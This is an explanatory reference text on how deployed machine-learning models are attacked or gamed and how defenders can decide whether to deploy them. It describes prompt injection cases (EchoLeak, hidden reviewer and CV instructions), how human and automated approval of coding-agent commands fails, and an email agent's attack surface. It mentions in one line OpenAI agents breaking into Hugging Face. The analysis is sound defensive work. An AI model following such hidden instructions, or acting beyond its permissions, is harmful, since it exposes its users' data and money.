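A defender can also use a learned model to find flaws in software before attackers do. Hoffman thought in 2021 that automated testing for flaws might be among the uses most ready for machine learning at scale, because the security of the model itself matters less. A spammer wants to fool a spam filter, but a developer's search tool usually has nobody feeding it deceptive inputs. (Someone who contributes code with a deliberate flaw would be an exception.)

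The developer can also check many of the results directly. If the model flags an input that crashes a program, the developer can run the program on that input. Checking a false report then takes a few minutes of computer time, whereas checking an intrusion alarm may take an hour of an analyst's time. Some flaws are harder to confirm. A program that shows one customer another customer's bills may run without errors, so someone has to know that it shouldn't do this to recognize the flaw.

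Fixing a flaw gives a more lasting advantage than blocking a spam message. Suppose a program has 50 flaws, and a search tool finds 45 of them before release. If attackers later use a tool that finds the same 45, they will find nothing. But if their tool is equally good and its misses are unrelated to the first tool's, it will find on average 90 percent of the remaining five, and one may be enough for an attack. Developers therefore benefit from searching with several different tools, including those attackers are likely to use.

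Attackers' tools are also getting better, as OpenAI's agents showed when they broke into Hugging Face. Hoffman points out that an attacker's tool often has to work only once.

A fix for software already in use protects nobody until users install it. It can also help attackers, who can compare the old and new versions to see what the developer changed. Suppose half of the remaining users install an update every ten days. If attackers need 30 days to turn the fix into a working attack, 12.5 percent of users are still exposed when the attack is ready. If a model helps attackers do it in three days, 81 percent of users are still exposed. A developer who finds flaws ten times faster may therefore leave users worse off, unless the updates also reach them faster.

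An online service can avoid most of the delay in installing fixes because its owner changes the software in one place. Medical equipment and factory controls have some of the longest delays because their owners may have to stop using them to install an update. The same tool for finding errors could therefore make an online service safer but a factory less safe, since attackers could exploit the errors before the factory installs the fixes.

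### When correction keeps up

The fields differ more in how soon labels arrive than in how quickly attackers adapt. The entries below are rough judgements.

| Field | How attackers adapt | When true labels arrive | How the defender updates | Public results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | Reword messages, often daily | Minutes to days | On the provider's own servers | Over 99.9 percent of phishing and malware blocked, by Google's count |
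| Intrusion | Imitate normal activity | Days to months, or never | Locally, often with expert help | Mostly research data |
| Malware | Alter files, often daily | Hours to weeks | Often on each customer's computer | High test scores, with known bypasses |
| Card fraud | Change amounts and methods | Weeks to months, never for declined payments | On the bank's own servers | Few comparable figures |
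| Software flaws | Search for flaws that remain | Minutes, if a test can confirm the flaw | Users must install the fix | Depends on how quickly they do |

Spam filters succeed against attackers who adapt quickly and cheaply. Millions of users label mail for free, and the provider can change the model without any action from them. Most errors do little harm, and the provider can undo some of them by removing the message. Spammers also have to reuse an attack many times to make money, so the first few hundred reports can protect everyone else.

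Fast correction helps less when an attacker doesn't need to repeat an attack. A thief who tricks a finance director with one convincing letter may never use it again. By the time the company corrects its filter, the money is gone, and the correction protects only against similar letters. On this evidence, feedback matters most for bulk attacks, where each success is worth little. The case for putting the attacker's gain first is stronger when one success can pay for months of preparation.

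The public record probably makes defence look more successful than it is. Google published its 99.9 percent figure in a post that denied rumours of a security problem, and Microsoft's benchmarks compare its product with competing ones. A bank that abandons a fraud model after heavy losses has little reason to write about it, and the same may be true of a company that switches off an intrusion detector because it produced too many false alarms.

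Operators could settle much of the dispute by keeping a frozen copy of their model. They would run it in the background for, say, 30 days, without retraining it or acting on its answers, while the live model received its usual updates. Investigators would then check a random sample of cases, including ones that the live model had blocked, and work out what share of the attacks each version caught:

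| Frozen copy | Live model | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 80 percent | 99 percent | Attacks change quickly, and correction keeps up |
| 99 percent | 99 percent | Attacks hardly change, so correction has little to do |
| 80 percent | 80 percent | Attacks change quickly, and correction is too slow |

Ordinary change could also make the frozen copy worse, so the investigators would need to check which attacks it missed. For each new attack, they would need four dates: when someone first used it, when the first correct label arrived, when the defender changed the model, and when the change reached the last user. They should also record the damage done between those dates.

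## How often are deployed models attacked or gamed?

Technically sophisticated attacks on models seem to be rare so far, but people routinely game decision rules. How often each happens affects whether it is worth preparing for attacks. Slow correction does little harm if nobody attacks, and a company that prepares for every possible attack may pay for a more expensive and less accurate model than it needed. Someone who judges the risk mainly by what an attacker could gain would prepare anyway, on the grounds that any model worth fooling will eventually be attacked.

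### Eight reported attacks

Raff and colleagues, who advise most companies against robust models, went through the public record. They started from a list of real-world attacks on learned models that MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, keeps under the name Atlas. They dropped cases without a second source and cases in which people had done everything by hand, then added some well-known research papers that called their attacks practical. That left eight cases. For each one, they looked for six reasons to doubt that it showed a real risk:

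1. The attacker had an easier way to reach the same goal.
2. The attack would not get a real attacker what they wanted.
3. The defender could largely have prevented it with existing methods from outside machine learning.
4. It took place in a purely academic setting, without the full system that would surround the model in use.
5. Academics attacked a realistic or even a live system, but without malice, and it isn't clear who else would want to.
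6. An outsider reported the flaw and the company responded, with no confirmed use by criminals.

| Case | What happened | Reasons for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese tax office | Thieves fooled a face check and collected $77 million | 3 |
| Search results | Google accused Microsoft's Bing of copying its results | None |
| Cylance antivirus | Added text made malware look harmless | 6 |
| Proofpoint spam filter | Data in delivered emails let outsiders build a substitute model | 2, 6 |
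| Face recognition service | A badly configured server exposed its code and training data | 6 |
| Machine translation | Researchers copied a model by querying it | 2, 4, 5 |
| Face recognition | A printed sticker on a hat hid the wearer's identity | 1, 2, 4 |
| Voice check | A sound played during speech let an impostor through | 2, 3, 4 |

The last three cases are demonstrations by researchers, and the three above them are disclosed flaws. Microsoft denied copying in the way Google described. The tax office theft is the only case that is clearly a malicious act with a victim. The thieves animated photographs of other people with deepfake software so that the faces seemed to respond to the camera, and sent the government invoices under the stolen identities.

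Some of the doubts are convincing. The sticker worked much less well against other face recognition models, and a strange pattern on a person's hat will probably attract more attention from a guard. The translation attack copied one pair of languages, while a commercial service offers over 100 languages, so a thief would have to repeat the attack more than 5,000 times to copy the whole service.

The third reason doesn't show that such attacks are rare. Raff and colleagues are probably right that in-person registration and a cryptographic key would have stopped the tax office thieves, and this is good advice for other offices. But the tax office didn't use them, and it lost the money.

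The selection also leaves out attacks made by hand. Tay, a Microsoft chatbot, learned from the messages people sent it, and Twitter users taught it to write racist posts. This poisoning attack harmed Microsoft, but Raff and colleagues excluded it because the users had needed no algorithm. Their review therefore can't show how often people attack models.

### Attackers who guess

Most attackers probably work by hand or with simple tools. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argue in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* that research has concentrated on the wrong methods. A gradient shows which small change to an input would most affect the model's answer, and computing one requires a copy of the model or a good substitute. In the few recorded failures of deployed systems, the attackers guessed, either at random or with a rough rule of thumb.

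Many deployed models are also hard to study from outside. An intruder who sets off a detector may lose access hours later, after an analyst has reviewed the alarm, and never learn which action triggered it. Academic attackers usually have an easier target. Apruzzese and colleagues examined 88 papers on attacks and defences from four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021, and found that 80 percent used standard benchmarks and 63 percent dealt with images.

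In 2022, Konstantin Berlin, the head of AI at the security company Sophos, argued that computing a deceptive input takes much less effort than building a tool that produces many different attacks without a recognisable pattern. Sophos already faced plenty of more common attacks that got past its detection, so he saw no reason to give this one priority. According to Raff and colleagues, malware authors can evade modern antivirus products even more easily with ready-made "packing" tools that disguise a file's contents.

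Surveys suggest that few companies have prepared for attacks on their models. In a 2020 survey of 28 organisations, most didn't know how to respond to questions about such attacks, and only six were ready to assign staff to building robust models. Most were mainly worried about poisoning. When other researchers asked hundreds of practitioners about countermeasures in 2022, the general response was still to ask why they should bother. In 2020, the consultancy Gartner predicted that 30 percent of cyberattacks would involve poisoned training data, stolen models or deceptive inputs by 2022. Nothing Apruzzese and colleagues report from the end of 2022 suggests attacks on that scale.

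These surveys measured how much attention companies paid to attacks, though, and a company is unlikely to find attacks on its model if it has assigned nobody to look for them. The surveys also predate the spread of AI agents. Newer work mostly repeats the earlier finding. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a paper on intrusion detection, cites Apruzzese's work for the claim that there is no concrete evidence of a real intruder using gradients.

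Even if that is still true, it doesn't cover every kind of attack. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) points out that an attacker without gradients can make random changes, test them and keep whichever works best. A spammer who tries synonyms until a message gets through is also attacking the filter.

### Ordinary gaming

The evidence on gaming is much stronger. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020), in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, collect examples from welfare programmes, which often judge a household's income by what it owns. After a census in Indonesia added a question about flat-screen televisions, people under-reported owning one by 16 percent in a follow-up survey. In Colombia, local officials learned the rule for benefit eligibility, and they and others then gamed it. The manipulation amounted to 7 percent of the national health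 and social security budget.

People treat learned models the same way. In Kenya, 27 percent of adults had an outstanding "digital credit" loan at the time of the study. The lenders' apps score applicants by how they use their phones. *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (2025), a later version of the paper, quotes a 2015 Bloomberg report about a fraudster who spent several months studying one such lender with 30 SIM cards. He queried its model as a black box until he understood how it approved loans, then took $30,000 in a day and vanished. This real attack doesn't appear among the eight cases.

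### A field experiment in Kenya

Björkegren and colleagues wanted to measure gaming directly. Financial regulations prevented them from making loans, so they built an app that resembled a lender's and paid people according to what it predicted about them. In Nairobi, 1,557 smartphone owners installed the app, which recorded more than 1,000 features of how they used their phones, but not the content of calls or messages.

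1. In control weeks, participants received a flat payment whatever they did. This showed their natural behaviour, from which the researchers trained a standard model to predict characteristics such as income.
2. In other weeks, the app paid a random amount for one kind of behaviour, for instance 3 Kenyan shillings (about 3 US cents) for each text sent in the evening. This showed how easily people could change it.
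3. In the last stage, the payment depended on the model's guess. Some participants could earn up to 1,000 shillings, about $10, if the app took them for high earners. The researchers randomly chose which rule scored each person and whether that person saw it.

People sent about 25 more texts a week for each cent they were offered per text, although this estimate is very imprecise. They called only half an extra person for each cent offered per person called in working hours. Payments for missed incoming calls also led people to send more texts, perhaps to ask their friends to ring them.

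To predict such responses, Björkegren and colleagues assume that each further change in behaviour costs more than the last. Moving a behaviour d units away from its natural level costs ½cd², where c measures how hard the behaviour is to change. If the rule pays β per unit, the person's net gain is

βd − ½cd²,

which is largest at d = β/c. The estimated c is 0.035 for texts sent and 0.48 for calls made, in cents. A reward of one cent each should therefore produce about 29 more texts but only two more calls.

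A robust rule uses weights chosen to predict well after people have changed their behavior to game it. The standard rule for income added 0.625 cents for each call made and deducted 0.395 cents for each text sent. The robust rule reduced the amount for calls slightly, to 0.542 cents, but cut the deduction for texts to 0.107 cents. It also replaced incoming texts with evening texts, which are somewhat harder to change.

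Participants who saw a rule for income made about 14 more calls a week than in control weeks and sent about 17 fewer texts. Those who knew only that the app was looking for high earners made about five fewer calls on average and sent about 12 more texts. None of these four changes is statistically significant. Across all the characteristics in the study, 75 percent of the estimated changes went in the rewarded direction when people saw the rule, compared with 38.5 percent when they didn't.

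The next figures show the typical error in the weekly payment, meaning how far it was from what the person's true characteristics called for.

| | Standard rule | Rule that anticipates gaming |
|---|---|---|
| Participants don't see the rule | $3.78 | $3.71 |
| Participants see the rule | $4.64 | $4.13 |

Showing people the standard rule raised its error by 23 percent. When people were shown the robust rule, its error was 9.3 percent higher than that of the standard rule kept secret. The robust rule's error was therefore 11 percent lower than the standard rule's when both were disclosed. This difference is statistically significant across all characteristics together, but not for income alone. The 2020 version of the paper put it at 13 percent.

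These gains are modest, and the setting was rather artificial. Phone use explained only about 3 percent of the variation in income, and the typical error was about as large as the average payment, so even the better rule was inaccurate. A lender with a more accurate model would have more to lose from gaming.

The experiment shows that ordinary phone users will game a model for a few dollars once they know the rule. It is weaker evidence of how many would do so unprompted, because the researchers invited everyone to try. At enrolment, they had also discussed with participants how to change different kinds of behaviour, to imitate what borrowers might discover over a longer period.

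Secrecy worked well here, since people who had to guess the rule often guessed wrong. But they had little chance to learn, because the challenges changed from week to week. According to the 2026 appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, nobody faced a secret rule after seeing a disclosed one for the same characteristic. The fraudster with 30 SIM cards, by contrast, had months to learn about a single lender.

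Retraining did not reliably counter gaming in a simulation by Björkegren and colleagues, in which a lender retrained the standard model after each round of gaming. After about four rounds the model did nearly as well as the robust rule, but then it got worse. When the target was intelligence, it ended up less accurate than before any retraining.

A lender could instead estimate the cost of gaming before launch. The researchers asked 171 people to predict how Kenyans would respond to the payments. The predicted costs had a correlation of only 0.30 with the measured costs, but in simulations, a rule based on these predictions still did much better than the standard rule for one of two characteristics and about as well for the other.

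### Hidden instructions since 2025

Attackers need less technical skill against language models, because they can write the attack in ordinary sentences. The best-known flaw of this kind is EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711). Researchers at Aim Security found that one email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that searches a company's mail and files, pass internal data to the sender without the recipient clicking on anything. Copilot combined the three powers that Willison warns about. Aim Security disclosed the flaw in June 2025, after Microsoft had fixed it, and Microsoft said that no customers were affected.

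People do try to game models outside the laboratory. In July 2025 Nikkei reported finding hidden instructions in 17 research manuscripts from 14 institutions, for any language model reading the paper to review it favourably. One author defended this as a trap for reviewers who leave their work to a chatbot. The New York Times reported in October 2025 that some job applicants were hiding instructions in their CVs and that recruiters had begun to look for them, so some real recruiters are now in the position of the one in David C's example.

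In both cases, people with something to gain tried to influence a decision. The reports don't establish how often a model followed the hidden instructions, or whether anyone had a paper accepted or got a job because of them. But a hidden sentence takes only a minute to write, so the practice may become common even if the chance of success is small.

### Why the counts mislead

A successful evasion usually appears in the defender's records as an ordinary approval. Skilled attackers are also harder to notice than clumsy ones, so known cases underrepresent them. Suppose a bank faces 900 clumsy attacks and 100 skilled ones, and notices 450 of the clumsy attacks and two of the skilled ones. Skilled attacks make up 10 percent of all the attacks but only 0.4 percent of those the bank knows about.

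Apruzzese and colleagues could also have missed attacks. One of their case studies looked at phishing pages that a security company's detector could not classify confidently, and found no evidence of inputs designed with the methods of academic research. Those pages were a sensible place to look, but a really good attack would probably make the detector classify the page as harmless with high confidence, which would keep it out of the sample.

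Public lists probably contain too many flaws and demonstrations compared with thefts, because researchers usually want to publish the flaws they find, while companies have little reason to publish their losses. Software flaws are also given public reference numbers, but a lender has no similar register for reporting that applicants have learned to game its rule.

Commercial interests can bias claims about how often models are attacked, in either direction. A company that sells protection for models benefits if customers are alarmed, while one that sells other security products benefits if they think ordinary precautions are enough. Raff works for CrowdStrike, a company of the second kind. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* has a co-author who worked for Robust Intelligence, a company of the first kind, so its reassuring conclusion is somewhat more credible.

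Even a perfect record of past attacks would be weak evidence of how often rare ones happen. If attacks arrive at random at an average rate of r per year, the chance of seeing none in T years is e^(−rT), which falls to 5 percent when rT is about 3. A company that has had no attacks in five years can therefore be 95 percent confident only that the rate was below 0.6 attacks a year. If one attack would cost $10 million, the expected loss could still be as high as $6 million a year.

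The rate of attacks can also jump when a successful attack would bring in more money. Suppose learning a lender's rule takes $10,000 worth of work, and a fraudster can manage 100 false identities. If the lender gives new borrowers at most $50, the fraudster can steal only $5,000, so an attack would lose money. If the lender raises the limit to $200, the fraudster can steal $20,000, and an attack becomes profitable. The lender can't use its clean record under the old limit to predict how often it will be attacked under the new one. Raff and colleagues give a similar reason for the lack of such attacks on hospitals, where criminals currently find ransomware more profitable.

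Defenders should expect gaming wherever people can easily change an input and gain from it, even if no one has reported a case. Attacks that require expertise are rare, and defenders can reasonably rely on that as long as thieves have an easier way to get the same money.

### What reporting would settle it

Better reports would separate demonstrations, disclosed flaws, failed attempts and successful attacks. They would also state how the defender found out, what the attacker had to know about the model, how much the attack cost both sides, and how many decisions the model made over the same period, which is needed to turn a list of incidents into a rate. Reports should count attackers separately from attempts, since the fraudster with 30 SIM cards was one attacker. Companies would probably report more if a regulator or industry body kept their names confidential.

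Comparing two independent sources can help estimate how many frauds both missed. Suppose customers' complaints reveal 60 fraudulent approvals and other banks report 50, including ten of the same ones. The complaints then revealed 20 percent of the frauds that other banks reported. If they revealed the same share of all frauds, the total is about 300, of which the two sources found only 100. The true total is higher if some frauds are hard for anyone to notice.

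Gaming is in some ways easier to measure than attacks, because a defender doesn't have to identify the people who do it. Suppose a lender has 1,000 applicants with scores from 590 to 599 and 1,000 with scores from 600 to 609. After it publishes a cut-off of 600, it has 700 in the lower range and 1,300 in the upper. If nothing else has changed, about 300 people have raised their scores to reach the cut-off.

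Lenders can then use repayments to tell whether the newcomers to the upper group became better borrowers or faked their scores. Suppose 5 percent of the original group default. If the 300 newcomers are now equally good borrowers, the group's default rate stays at 5 percent. If they faked their scores and 15 percent of them default, the group's rate rises to about 7.3 percent. Lenders already have these figures and could publish them without revealing anything about individual applicants.

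## Sorting decision problems into classes, with worked cases

A lender can learn from its own records that 300 applicants have gamed its model, but it can't learn from those records whether to stop using the model or just lower the limit on first loans. That choice depends on the attacker's gain, the gaps in feedback, the cost of an error and the limits around the model. The procedure below combines these four factors in a way that is original to this reference, and nobody has tested it.

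### Five questions and four outcomes

The defender asks these questions in order:

1. Who gains from a wrong answer, and what does it cost them to change the input?
2. Can they keep trying without anyone noticing, for example on a copy of the model or under false names?
3. When does the defender learn the truth, and for which decisions?
4. What is the largest loss before correction, and can anyone undo it?
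5. Can somebody check the output before it takes effect, or limit what it sets off? If so, the defender estimates the loss again with the check or limit in place.

The first question is whether anyone gains from an error, because the answer changes how to estimate the loss. If nobody gains, the defender can use the model's measured error rate. If somebody does, an attack that works once may work every time until the defender fixes the flaw. For example, suppose a shop's model approves 1,000 refunds a day of up to $40 each, and 1 percent of them are wrong. If the shop finds errors after a week, ordinary errors cost it at most $2,800. If customers discover a phrase that always gets a refund, the loss could reach $280,000.

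The shop compares this figure with the largest loss it is willing to bear, which it should choose before it sees the estimate. There are four outcomes:

- Deploy with ordinary monitoring if nobody gains much from an error, and users see most errors and can fix them cheaply.
- Deploy with capped losses and fast retraining if people do gain, but the largest loss is bearable and the defender gets labels for both kinds of answer, if necessary by testing a random sample.
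- Use the model as advice with an independent check if a single error could be unbearable or irreversible, but somebody who doesn't rely on the model can catch it in time.
- Do not let the model decide if no such check exists, or if its answer carries little information, because people control the input or because the outcome is hard to predict.

Sometimes nobody can say how bad one of the possible errors would be. *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) uses such cases as exercises for language models. In one, a student has passed none of nine courses. The model is given a figure for how bad it is to miss a student who is about to drop out, but not for how bad an unnecessary intervention is. Without the second figure, it can't set a threshold for intervening, however likely the student is to leave. The right answer is to give a probability, name the missing figure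 and make no decision. A deployed model that lacks such a figure can likewise give advice at most.

A model's two answers can also belong in different classes. When an antivirus program blocks a harmless file, the user notices and can usually undo the block, but if it approves a harmful file, the user may lose everything on the computer. It therefore makes sense to let the program block files on its own, while the computer still restricts what approved files can do.

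### What makes a check independent

People who check a model's output may catch very little. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers approved or refused the commands of a coding agent. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced one of the ordinary ones, and only 13.6 percent of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. An automated check stopped 89 percent of the same commands.

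Using both checks would have raised the share of commands caught only from 89.0 to 89.6 percent. The automated check missed 116 commands, and the testers caught six of them. At a catch rate of 13.6 percent, they would have caught about 16, so they apparently tended to miss the same commands as the software.

Anthropic published these results when it made the automated check the default, so it had an interest in them. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, which gave them less reason to be careful. In ordinary use, though, people approve 97 percent of the agent's individual requests. They reject 39 percent of its plans, which suggests that it is better to ask about a few large decisions than many small ones. (Some of them may reject a plan as a matter of taste and not of safety.)

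How closely people check a model's answers also depends on how well it has done so far. *Position* (2025), a paper on attacks against people who decide with a model's help, describes a loop in which a person's judgement of the model's past answers, along with their self-confidence and the difficulty of the task, affects whether they accept the next answer. An attacker could exploit this by waiting until a long run of good answers has made the staff careless.

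In this procedure, a check is independent if the checker uses information that the attacker can't alter and reaches a conclusion before seeing the model's answer. The defender can measure how good the check is by planting known errors and counting how many the checker finds.

### Ten problems

The outcomes below assume a typical design, and different figures could change several of them.

| Problem | Who gains, and can they practise? | When the truth arrives | Largest loss | Check or limit | Outcome |
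|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcribing one's own speech | Nobody | At once, on the screen | A little retyping | The user reads the text | Ordinary monitoring |
| Product recommendation | Outside sellers, through fake reviews | Days, but only for products shown | A poor purchase, usually returnable | The customer chooses | Ordinary monitoring; capped losses if outside sellers compete |
| Spam | Senders, who test on their own accounts | Minutes to days, mostly for delivered mail | Small per message | The provider can remove mail later | Capped losses |
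| Card fraud | Thieves, who try small payments first | Weeks, and never for declined payments | The card's limit, times the number of cards | Spending limits and calls to customers | Capped losses |
| Malware detection on customers' machines | Malware authors, who practise on their own copy | Hours to weeks, sometimes never | Many customers' files at once | Backups and restricted permissions | Capped losses, with other barriers behind it |
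| Reading medical scans | Hardly anyone | Weeks for false alarms, a year or more for missed tumours | A death | A doctor reads the scan too | Advice |
| Screening job applications | Applicants, who can reword a CV in minutes | Months, and never for rejected applicants | A career, if many employers use one model | A person reads the application | Advice |
| Predicting reoffending | Defendants, but they can't change their age or record | Years, and only for people released | A needless jail term or a violent crime | Nobody can check a prediction in advance | Do not let the model decide |
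| Allocating grants by language model | Every applicant, with a public chatbot to practise on | Years, and never for refused projects | The whole budget | A jury reads the applications | Do not let the model decide |
| Email agent that can pay | Anyone who can send an email | When the owner reads a statement | The whole account | None, as built | Do not let the model decide |

For job applications, the advice outcome applies only to tools that measure something relevant. In a talk transcribed by The Singju Post, Narayanan describes a journalist's test of software that scored video job interviews. Digitally adding a bookshelf to the background changed the score radically, and so did a pair of glasses. Applicants can buy glasses, and a score that depends on them isn't useful even as advice. A model that checks applications for a licence the job requires is more useful, because the employer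 can ask to see it.

Predicting reoffending falls into the strictest class even though defendants can hardly game it. The court has nothing to check the prediction against, and people disagree about how much harm a needless year in jail does. A judge's unaided guess isn't necessarily more accurate. Narayanan notes that simple formulas have often beaten experts with years of training, because people judge the same facts differently from one day to the next. A court could consult a short published formula and still leave the decision to the judge.

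### Allocating grants

Grants are the clearest case in the table. A grant can be worth hundreds of thousands of dollars, and the applicant writes the text that the model reads. Removing hidden instructions wouldn't stop applicants from gaming the model in other ways. AMBCrypto quotes Buterin on a milder kind of gaming, which he compares to "wearing a suit to look impressive and trustworthy" while committing fraud. He would have a human jury decide, with help from language models.

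The best-documented real case went wrong without anyone gaming the system. In 2025 the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting group, used ChatGPT to help choose which National Endowment for the Humanities grants to cancel. Two employees gave it project descriptions and asked whether each project related "at all to DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion), requesting a yes or no with an explanation in under 120 characters. According to The Spokesman-Review's *Judge rules DOGE’s cuts to humanities grants were unconstitutional*, they never told ChatGPT how they defined DEI.

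*DOGE cancelled a $349,000 grant to replace a museum's HVAC* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that ChatGPT flagged 1,057 of 1,163 projects. Eleven of the projects involved new heating or air conditioning, and ChatGPT flagged two of these. It flagged one, for a museum in North Carolina, because better preservation would help provide access to "diverse audiences".

DOGE could have checked these answers. CBS News' *Federal judge finds DOGE's elimination of humanities grants "unlawful"* reports that DOGE staff acknowledged examining no applications or underlying materials. The agency's own staff had made a list of grants, but DOGE used ChatGPT's list instead, according to the ACLS, an association of scholarly societies that sued over the cuts.

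Correction took about 13 months. DOGE cancelled more than 1,400 grants, worth over $100 million, in April 2025, and a federal judge ruled the cancellations unconstitutional in May 2026 (WTOP News, *Judge rules Trump administration’s cancellation of humanities grants was unconstitutional*, 2026). She ordered the government to withdraw the termination letters but did not order it to pay the money immediately. The museum had recovered about 70 percent of its $349,000 award, which left it about $105,000 short.

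A more accurate model probably wouldn't have saved most of the grants. ChatGPT cleared 106 projects, but DOGE kept only 42, and the agency's acting chairman wrote that DOGE also wanted to reduce the deficit. The government argued that any discrimination came from ChatGPT. KSL's *Judge rules humanities grant terminations by DOGE were unlawful, discriminatory* quotes the judge's reply that the government "cannot escape liability for DOGE's work by scapegoating ChatGPT".

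### Reading medical scans

The four views disagree about medical scans. Someone who looks first at who gains from a wrong answer sees little to worry about. Patients want the right answer and can't easily alter a scan, so the model's accuracy in tests should last, though a clinic that earns more from each extra treatment might want a wrong answer. Someone who looks first at the harm from errors would object that a missed tumour can kill.

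Feedback is partly a reason to deploy the model and partly a reason not to. The hospital tests the patients whom the model flags, so it learns about false alarms within weeks. It may learn of a missed tumour only when the patient comes back ill a year later. If a new scanner makes the model miss more tumours, hundreds of patients may have gone home before anyone notices.

For those who think the surrounding system determines whether a model is safe to deploy, one compromise is to have a doctor read every scan as well. Suppose 100 of 20,000 patients have cancer. The doctor would miss 20 of them and the model 15, and each would wrongly flag 5 percent of the healthy patients. The hospital recalls anyone either of them flags.

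| Who reads the scans | Cancers missed | Healthy patients recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor alone | 20 | 995 |
| Model alone | 15 | 995 |
| Both, with independent errors | 3 | 1,940 |
| Both, but the doctor copies the model | 15 | 995 |

Compared with the doctor alone, two independent readings find 17 more cancers but raise 945 more false alarms, or about 56 for each extra cancer. Most hospitals would probably accept that. In practice, the doctor's and the model's errors overlap, because a faint tumour is hard for both to detect, so the true result lies somewhere between the last two rows. A doctor who sees the model's answer first and always agrees with it adds nothing but expense, so the doctor should write down an opinion before the model's answer appears.

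The procedure therefore makes the model an adviser, which assumes there is a doctor to advise. Without a model, a clinic with no one to read scans would miss all 100 cancers. A model that finds 85 of them is much better, even if nobody checks its results, provided the clinic can treat the patients it flags.

### The email agent, one power at a time

The email agent in the table reads messages from strangers, has access to its owner's mail and bank account, and can send messages and money. Suppose the account holds $20,000 and the owner checks it once a month. An attacker can practice on another copy of the product and then send one email. The owner could lose all the money and probably wouldn't get it back.

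Under Meta's Rule of Two, such an agent would lose one of its three powers. Meta's worked example is a similar agent called Email-Bot, which can't make payments. Choosing which power to remove matters more when the agent can also make payments.

One option is to let Email-Bot read only messages from people the owner trusts, such as close friends, so that a stranger's hidden instruction never reaches the model. This makes theft less likely, but a thief who takes over a friend's account can still steal the whole $20,000. The agent also becomes less useful, since most bills don't come from friends. Email-Bot moves to the class with capped losses only if the bank adds a limit. If the limit is $200 a day and the owner notices the theft within two days, the largest loss is $400.

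The owner could instead take away the private data. Meta's version runs in a test environment with nothing to steal, but there it can't manage anyone's real mail. A more practical agent could have its own email address for bills and a prepaid card with $100 on it. An attacker could still steal the $100, and the owner may accept that risk. The company that sells the agent may not, because an attacker whose email works on 10,000 customers could steal $1 million. The same agent can therefore belong to one class for its owner and another for its maker.

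Alternatively, the owner can remove the agent's power to act alone. The agent then serves as an adviser, preparing each payment for the owner to confirm. Meta warns that users may confirm without checking. Even a careful owner may be misled if the agent's explanation comes from the attacker's email, such as a claim that the electricity company has a new bank account. The owner should ignore the explanation and compare the account number with the one on an earlier bill.

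The most useful design probably keeps all three powers but limits the last one. The agent may pay only companies that the owner has paid before, at the same account number, and up to twice the usual monthly bill. The owner must approve all other payments. With 12 such companies and an average bill of $150, an attacker can make the agent overpay by at most $1,800 a month. The money goes to companies that have no part in the fraud and will normally refund it. Replies need a similar limit, because otherwise the attacker can ask the agent for the owner's private mail instead. With both limits, the agent belongs in the class with capped losses, although the same language model could empty the account without them.

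### How published classifications sort the same cases

Most published classifications sort problems by one property, so they often put the same problem in different classes when it is easy in one respect and hard in another. Narayanan sorts by the kind of task, Zhao by the quality of feedback, and Varshney by the harm an error can cause.

| Problem | Narayanan | Zhao | Varshney | Combined procedure |
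|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcribing one's own speech | Perception, rapid progress | Not listed | Type B, less costly errors | Ordinary monitoring |
| Recommendation | Judgement, improving | Adversarial, if people game the ranking | Type B | Ordinary monitoring or capped losses |
| Spam | Judgement, improving | Noisy | Type B | Capped losses |
| Predicting reoffending | Social outcome, dubious | Not listed | Type A, harmful errors | Do not let the model decide |
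| Face check at a door | Perception, rapid progress | Noisy, as image classification | Not listed | Depends on what is behind the door |

Face recognition is the best example of the conflict. When a model sorts its owner's holiday photographs, nobody gains from an error and the owner sees it at once, so the task is correctly classed as perception. When the same model controls the door of a drug storeroom, a thief has a reason to fool it. The staff notice when it refuses a colleague, but they may never notice that it admitted an impostor.

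The model's overall accuracy can hide this because impostors are a tiny share of the people at the door. The intrusion detector that never raised an alarm had the same problem. Requiring a badge as well would help much more than making the model slightly more accurate.

These conflicts don't show that any of the classifications is wrong. Zhao says the levels have no sharp boundaries and a small change in a problem can move it from one level to another. The arrival of a thief is such a change. Narayanan's groups mostly describe how accurate a model can become, not whether somebody will attack it, and an employer who buys a face check needs to know both.

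### When to sort a problem again

A problem can change class while the model stays the same. The defender should go through the questions again after any of these changes:

- New users. A company opens an assistant to the public that used to read only its employees' messages, so strangers can now write to it.
- Higher value. A face check that used to guard a stationery cupboard now guards the drug store.
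- A published model. Attackers can now practise on their own copy. According to CSET's *Hacking AI*, a policy report from Georgetown University, developers often can't patch flaws in learned models the way they patch ordinary software.
- Slower labels. Customers start to take ten days instead of two to report thefts.
- Cheaper attacks. Suppose a tailored scam letter earns its sender $20 on average. If it costs $50 to write, nobody sends it. If a language model writes it for five cents, everyone in the company may get one.
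- More decisions. *Queue & AI* (2026), a theoretical paper on how AI affects workflows, warns that a deployment may look safe at launch and become risky when rising volume exposes rare failures. A fault that affects one case in 100,000 appears about once in eight years at 1,000 cases a month, but monthly at 100,000.

The paper also describes the reverse change, in which a deployment that fails at first becomes worthwhile as the model learns from its reviewers. The defender could then move routine cases to the model and keep unusual ones for people. But reviewers who see fewer ordinary cases may get less practice, so the defender should also retest the human check.

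It helps to write down in advance which values would change a problem's class. The shop in the refund example risks $40,000 for each day an attack goes unnoticed. If it can bear a loss of $500,000, it should sort the problem again once errors take more than 12 days to find. If the delay stays at a week, it should do so before it handles more than about 1,785 refunds a day.

### Where the procedure can fail

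The procedure relies heavily on guesses about attackers. The defender must estimate what attackers gain, what an attack requires and how often they can try, and the people who know this rarely disclose it. A company with no recorded attacks may have failed to notice them. Even for ordinary gaming, the predictions that Björkegren and colleagues collected for their Kenyan experiment were only weakly related to what people did.

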